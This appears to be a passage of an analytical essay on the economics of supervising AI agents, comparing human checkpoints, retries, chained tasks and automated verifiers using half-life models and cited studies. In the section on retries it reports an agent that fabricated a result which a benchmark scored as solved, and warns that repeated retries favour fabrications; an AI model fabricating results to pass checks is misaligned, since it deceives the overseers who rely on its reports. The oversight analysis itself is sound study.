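| 0.25 | 84% | 98% | 1.2 | 2 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 1.9 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| 3.7 | 8% | 77% | 10 | 2.6 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 8 | 0.4% | 57% | 147 | 4.6 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 14 | 0.006% | 38% | 6,200 | 5.3 hours | 3.8 hours |
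| 33 | almost 0 | 10% | 870 million | 3.4 hours | 1.0 hour |

The ratio of the two success rates is 2^(dL/h), which grows without limit as tasks get longer, so by that measure the longest tasks always benefit most. But a huge ratio can compare a poor chance of success with almost none, as in the last row. The ratio also depends heavily on assuming that all tasks have the same constant hazard. In the earlier mixture of hard tasks (a half-life of 30 minutes) and easy ones (four hours), the same checks raise success on eight-hour tasks from 13% to 60%. That is nearly as many percentage points as in the table, but the ratio is under 5 instead of 147.

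The difference between the success rates rises and then falls. It is greatest when 2^(−dL/h) = 1 − d, which gives

L = h × log₂(1/(1 − d)) / d.

If a reviewer catches 90% of errors (d = 0.9), checks help most on tasks 3.7 half-lives long, where they raise success from 8% to 77%. If the reviewer catches half the errors, checks help most at two half-lives, where they raise success from 25% to 50%. On longer tasks the gain shrinks, because checked success keeps falling while unchecked success is already close to zero and can't fall much further.

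A sound result on a longer task replaces more labour, so the gain per task peaks at a longer task length, about 14 half-lives for d = 0.9. This measure suits someone with one big project and a reviewer with spare time. The last column is more useful to someone with many possible jobs and too few reviewers. Labour replaced and reading time both grow in proportion to task length, so length cancels out, and the gain per hour of reading peaks where the difference in success rates does, at 3.7 half-lives. If human attention is scarce, which is a premise of the argument for autonomy, reviewers' time is best spent on tasks of medium length.

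### When checks repay the reading

If reading the agent's work takes 10% of the labour of doing the task, checks save labour when they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. With d = 0.9 and no fixed time per check, this holds for tasks between about 0.17 and 33 half-lives long, or from 10 minutes to 33 hours for an agent with a half-life of one hour. The agent rarely fails on shorter tasks, while on longer ones so many errors get past the reviewer that it would be better for a person to do the work. The net saving per task is greatest at about 11 half-lives, where it is four hours of labour for this agent.

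Adding a fixed amount of reviewer time to each check matters mainly for short tasks. If a reviewer needs a minute to get oriented before reading, and checks once at the end of each attempt, the shortest task worth checking lasts about 20 minutes instead of 10.

The catch rate matters far more. People caught about 45% of silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. At that rate, checks save labour only on tasks between 0.4 and 5.5 half-lives long, and they save at most about 17 minutes per task, compared with four hours at a catch rate of d = 0.9. Checkpoints would therefore rescue very long tasks only if reviewers were much better than those in the study, or if good automated tests ran before the review.

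Some work is worth less than the labour it would take, such as tidying old code that still runs. At d = 0.9, checks add at most 70 percentage points to the chance of success, so spending 10% of the labour on reading the agent's work is never justified if the result is worth less than about 14% of that labour. Nobody would supervise such work, and the argument for leaving an agent alone with it is correct at every task length, provided that failures are harmless.

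### When a wrong result does harm

Often they are not. Let m be the damage from a wrong result that nobody notices, as a multiple of what a sound result is worth. If an unchecked run succeeds with probability p and a checked one with probability q, the checks add

(1 + m)(q − p) − ρ

to the value of the task, in units of the labour it replaces. Harm therefore makes checking more valuable at every length. A wrong result that does as much damage as a sound one does good (m = 1) doubles the benefit of each percentage point.

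But harm also makes it less attractive to give an agent long tasks at all. When a wrong result does as much harm as a sound one does good (m = 1), an unchecked agent does more good than harm only on tasks shorter than one half-life. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and a 10% reading cost, the limit is 8.6 half-lives, compared with 33 when errors do no harm. When a wrong result does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, the limits are 0.14 half-lives without checks and 1.2 with them. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, those limits are eight minutes and 74 minutes. The more harm an error does, the shorter the tasks on which checkpoints are useful, because even a good reviewer lets too many errors through on long ones.

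### Starting again until a run succeeds

A firm could also skip checkpoints and rerun the whole task until an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, this takes 2^(L/h) runs on average for a task of length L and an agent with half-life h. Suppose a person has to read each finished run, and reading one takes 10% as long as doing the job. Once the task exceeds 3.3 half-lives, it takes more than ten attempts on average, so reading them takes longer than doing the job once. If the failure rate falls during the task along a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the limit rises to 7.4 half-lives. If the agent can never solve the task, retries don't help at any length.

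*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) estimates the cost per successful task, assuming a half-life of five hours, 80 agent steps per hour of human work, 22 cents per step, and a person who costs $150 an hour. An eight-hour task costs $597 with an agent, half what a person would charge. A 16-hour task costs $3,286, compared with $2,400 for a person, and a 40-hour task costs $243,000, compared with $6,000. The model includes the cost of oversight but does not multiply it by the number of attempts. For a 24-hour task, reading each of the 28 attempts at 15% of the human labour cost would add about $15,000 to the total of $15,574.

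Stakenborg also found that dividing the 24-hour task into four to eight parts would lower the cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. That seems too pessimistic. In the same model, a four-hour task costs $195, so six of them should cost about $1,170, a third of a person's $3,600. The charge for handing work from one part to the next, 10% of a person's hourly rate, is far too small to explain the difference. But Stakenborg rightly warns that many valuable tasks do not divide cleanly, and that each new part may lack background from earlier ones.

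Retries look much better when an automatic test can recognise a sound result for free, because only the agent's own cost then limits them. The table shows the longest task for which retries cost less than a person, and the length beyond which adding a reviewer with d = 0.9 and a 10% reading cost is cheaper. Reviewed runs use the same final test and start again if they fail it.

| Agent's cost as a share of a person's | Longest task worth retrying | Checks are cheaper beyond |
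|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 half-lives | 1.1 half-lives |
| 1% | 6.6 half-lives | 3.8 half-lives |
| 0.1% | 10 half-lives | 7.4 half-lives |

Each tenfold fall in the agent's price adds only 3.3 half-lives to the range, so cheap agents and a reliable final test can replace checkpoints on moderately long tasks but not on very long ones. If the test accepts fabricated results, repeating a task until a run passes will favour them wherever they are easier to produce than real ones. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that a benchmark scored as solved although the agent had fabricated the result.

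### What agents cost per hour

The agent's price therefore matters, and people disagree about where it is heading. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to estimate what an agent's work costs per hour of human time. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (OpenAI's o3) an hour. They cost far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

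If those prices are right, shorter segments have a further advantage. Suppose a two-hour job, for which a person would charge $240, divides without loss into 45-minute parts. GPT-5 gets each part right half the time, and a perfect reviewer checks each attempt for 10% of the human price. The agent's work then costs $52 and the review $48, for a total of $100. If GPT-5 instead attempts the whole job at once, also with even odds, it needs two attempts on average, which cost $480 before any review.

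Ord called the evidence moderate. He had only a few models to compare, and he suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in a reply. It found that successive leading models had not become more expensive relative to people at their 50% horizons. Among tasks the models completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to a person than shorter ones. Horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which responded to a related argument by Ord about training, similarly argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

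Redwood's findings would remove the extra saving from short segments, but not the saving from catching errors early. If an agent costs 1/32 as much as a person and the final test is free, retries are affordable for tasks up to five half-lives long. A reviewer who costs 10% as much as a person doing the work would then cost about three times as much as the agent. If Redwood is right, human review is already the expensive part of a checkpoint, and further cuts in agent prices will do little to reduce that expense.

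### One check at the end of a chain

Economists have studied where to put that human part. In the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a job is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and verify the output. AI can also carry out several steps in a row, which the model calls a chain, and then the person verifies only the last one. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. For a data scientist, AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report, while the scientist reads only the report. With t as the time for one round of instructions and verification, and q₁ to qₙ as the chances that the AI gets each step right, the expected human time is

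t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Their numerical example shows how far this can favour fewer checks:

| | Time to do by hand | Time to verify | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately to whoever can do it with less effort, the person does the first two by hand and the AI does the third, for a total of 35.4. Having the AI do all three and verifying each output takes 42.4. Having it do all three with one check at the end takes only 15.6, even though the chain succeeds just 26% of the time. The AI therefore does the second step, despite being bad at it, because stopping there would take more effort than failing.

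The result assumes that verifying the end of a chain takes the same time however much work lies behind it, an assumption not made in checkpoint arithmetic. A person who had to verify all three steps on every attempt would need 127 units of time. The chain stops being the better choice once each final check takes more than about 9 units, instead of the 4 in the example. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking might take longer for longer chains. They argue that chaining would still help if the extra checking for each added step took less time than the step would on its own. But they also assume that the person always recognises a wrong result. Singh and Pawar's results suggest that this gets harder towards the end of a chain, where later work can hide the original mistake.

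Even under the model's own assumptions, leaving an agent alone for very long wastes human time. If all steps are alike, human time per step is t/(n × qⁿ) for a chain of n steps. This is lowest when the chain is 1.44 half-lives long, which is also the upper limit that the checkpoint formula gives for the interval between checkpoints when reviews are very expensive. A job of eight half-lives would therefore have five or six checkpoints. The model also gives a reason to space them unevenly. Checkpoints belong where the work is easy to judge, and the first step in the example is a poor place for one because it takes as long to verify as to do.

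Demirer and colleagues also found that AI does neighbouring steps more often than chance would predict. The same kind of step is more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI does the steps next to it. They combined Anthropic's data on how people use AI with lists of tasks by occupation that a language model had put in order, and got similar results with business processes that practitioners had ordered. This fits the idea of chains but is only indirect evidence, because the data do not record where people checked the work.

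### Software in place of the reviewer

Checks do not have to take human time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks is moved between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, chose each move. Each call included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

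The MAKER system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because those often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without errors or human checks.

About one in a thousand short answers was wrong. At that rate the half-life is 693 moves, so the puzzle is more than 1,500 half-lives long, far longer than any task that human review could make likely to succeed in the examples above. If errors are independent, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, for three times the computation. A reviewer would have to catch 99.9999% of errors to do as well. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation rises slightly faster than the length of the task.

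MAKER works because each decision is tiny. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where p is the chance that one answer is right and k is the required lead. When p is one half, as for an agent on a task of one half-life, this is one half for every k, so voting on hour-long segments would achieve nothing for the agent in the earlier examples. Two sound pieces of software also rarely match word for word, which makes votes hard to count. And the researchers supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Finding a way to divide a job into such small steps may be most of the work, as Meyerson and colleagues recognise. A small trial in which agents divided up long multiplications themselves gave promising results.

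Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In two independent passes over 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, more moves than expected started with two wrong votes, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. On METR's tasks, agents usually get the same result on every try, so repeated mistakes would be a much bigger problem there.

Rahman and colleagues' trained verifier, Scout, instead picks the best of several finished runs. Under a constant hazard, its gain on Terminal-Bench is equivalent to a half-life 1.9 times as long. On BixBench, a set of biological analyses unlike anything in its training, it raised success only from 50.1% to 53.2%, equivalent to a half-life 1.1 times as long. But a verifier cannot pick a successful run if every run failed. On a task eight half-lives long, ten attempts include a success only 4% of the time. Selection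 therefore helps most on tasks that the agent sometimes completes, and the longest tasks still need step-by-step checks.

### How longer horizons move the range

All the limits above are in half-lives, so they change as agents improve. If half-lives double every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons, a tenfold increase takes 13 months. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors produces the same increase immediately. One who catches 45% does as much as three and a half months of progress.

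A firm that waits 13 months gets the same reliability without the reviewer. But it could give the better agent a reviewer too, and stay 13 months ahead as long as the reviewer keeps catching 90% of the errors. Catching that many may become harder, since better agents probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of the remaining ones will be subtle.

As agents improve, any particular job eventually becomes too easy to need checking. With d = 0.9 and a 10% reading overhead, checks on an eight-hour job become worthwhile when the agent's half-life reaches 14 minutes and stop being worthwhile when it reaches 47 hours. If the half-life doubles every four months, that growth takes about two and a half years. Meanwhile, checks become worthwhile on longer jobs. For an agent with a half-life of 12 hours, they are worthwhile on jobs from two hours to about ten working weeks.

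The job length at which checks save the most labour depends on which measurements of agents one trusts. If Naam's estimate for OpenAI's own work corresponds to a half-life of 50 minutes, checks on that work save the most labour on jobs of about nine hours, which is close to today's eight-hour jobs. If the half-life is 16 hours, in line with METR's longest horizons, they save the most on jobs of over four working weeks, which is far longer than today's.

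### One reviewer or ten times as many runs

The disagreement is clearest for a reviewer who spends an eight-hour day reading. If reading takes 10% as long as the work itself, the reviewer can cover 80 hours of agent work. When the jobs are 3.7 half-lives long and d = 0.9, this produces 62 hours of sound work. Unchecked agents would have to attempt 800 hours of such jobs to produce as much.

An advocate of autonomy can reply that 800 hours is not much. If agents cost 1% as much per hour as people, the extra runs cost about as much as the reviewer's day. Nobody has to wait for a reviewer, and the firm can scale up tenfold again without hiring anyone. This argument is strong if an automatic test can pick out the 8% of runs that succeeded, and it gets stronger as agents become cheaper.

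Without such a test, those sound results are mixed in with more than 700 hours' worth of flawed ones, and someone must read them all to find the sound ones. Extra runs also become impractical as tasks get longer. At 14 half-lives, the reviewer's day produces 30 hours' worth of sound results, and unchecked agents would need about 500,000 hours of attempts to match it. For tasks that long, agents could not plausibly become cheap enough to make up for the lack of checks.

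The weak point in the case for checkpoints is the human reviewer, who can miss errors. A reviewer who catches 45% of errors gets 19 hours' worth of sound results from a day spent on jobs that are 3.7 half-lives long. On jobs of eight half-lives, the day produces less than four hours' worth, and the reviewer would get twice as much done by doing the work without the agent.
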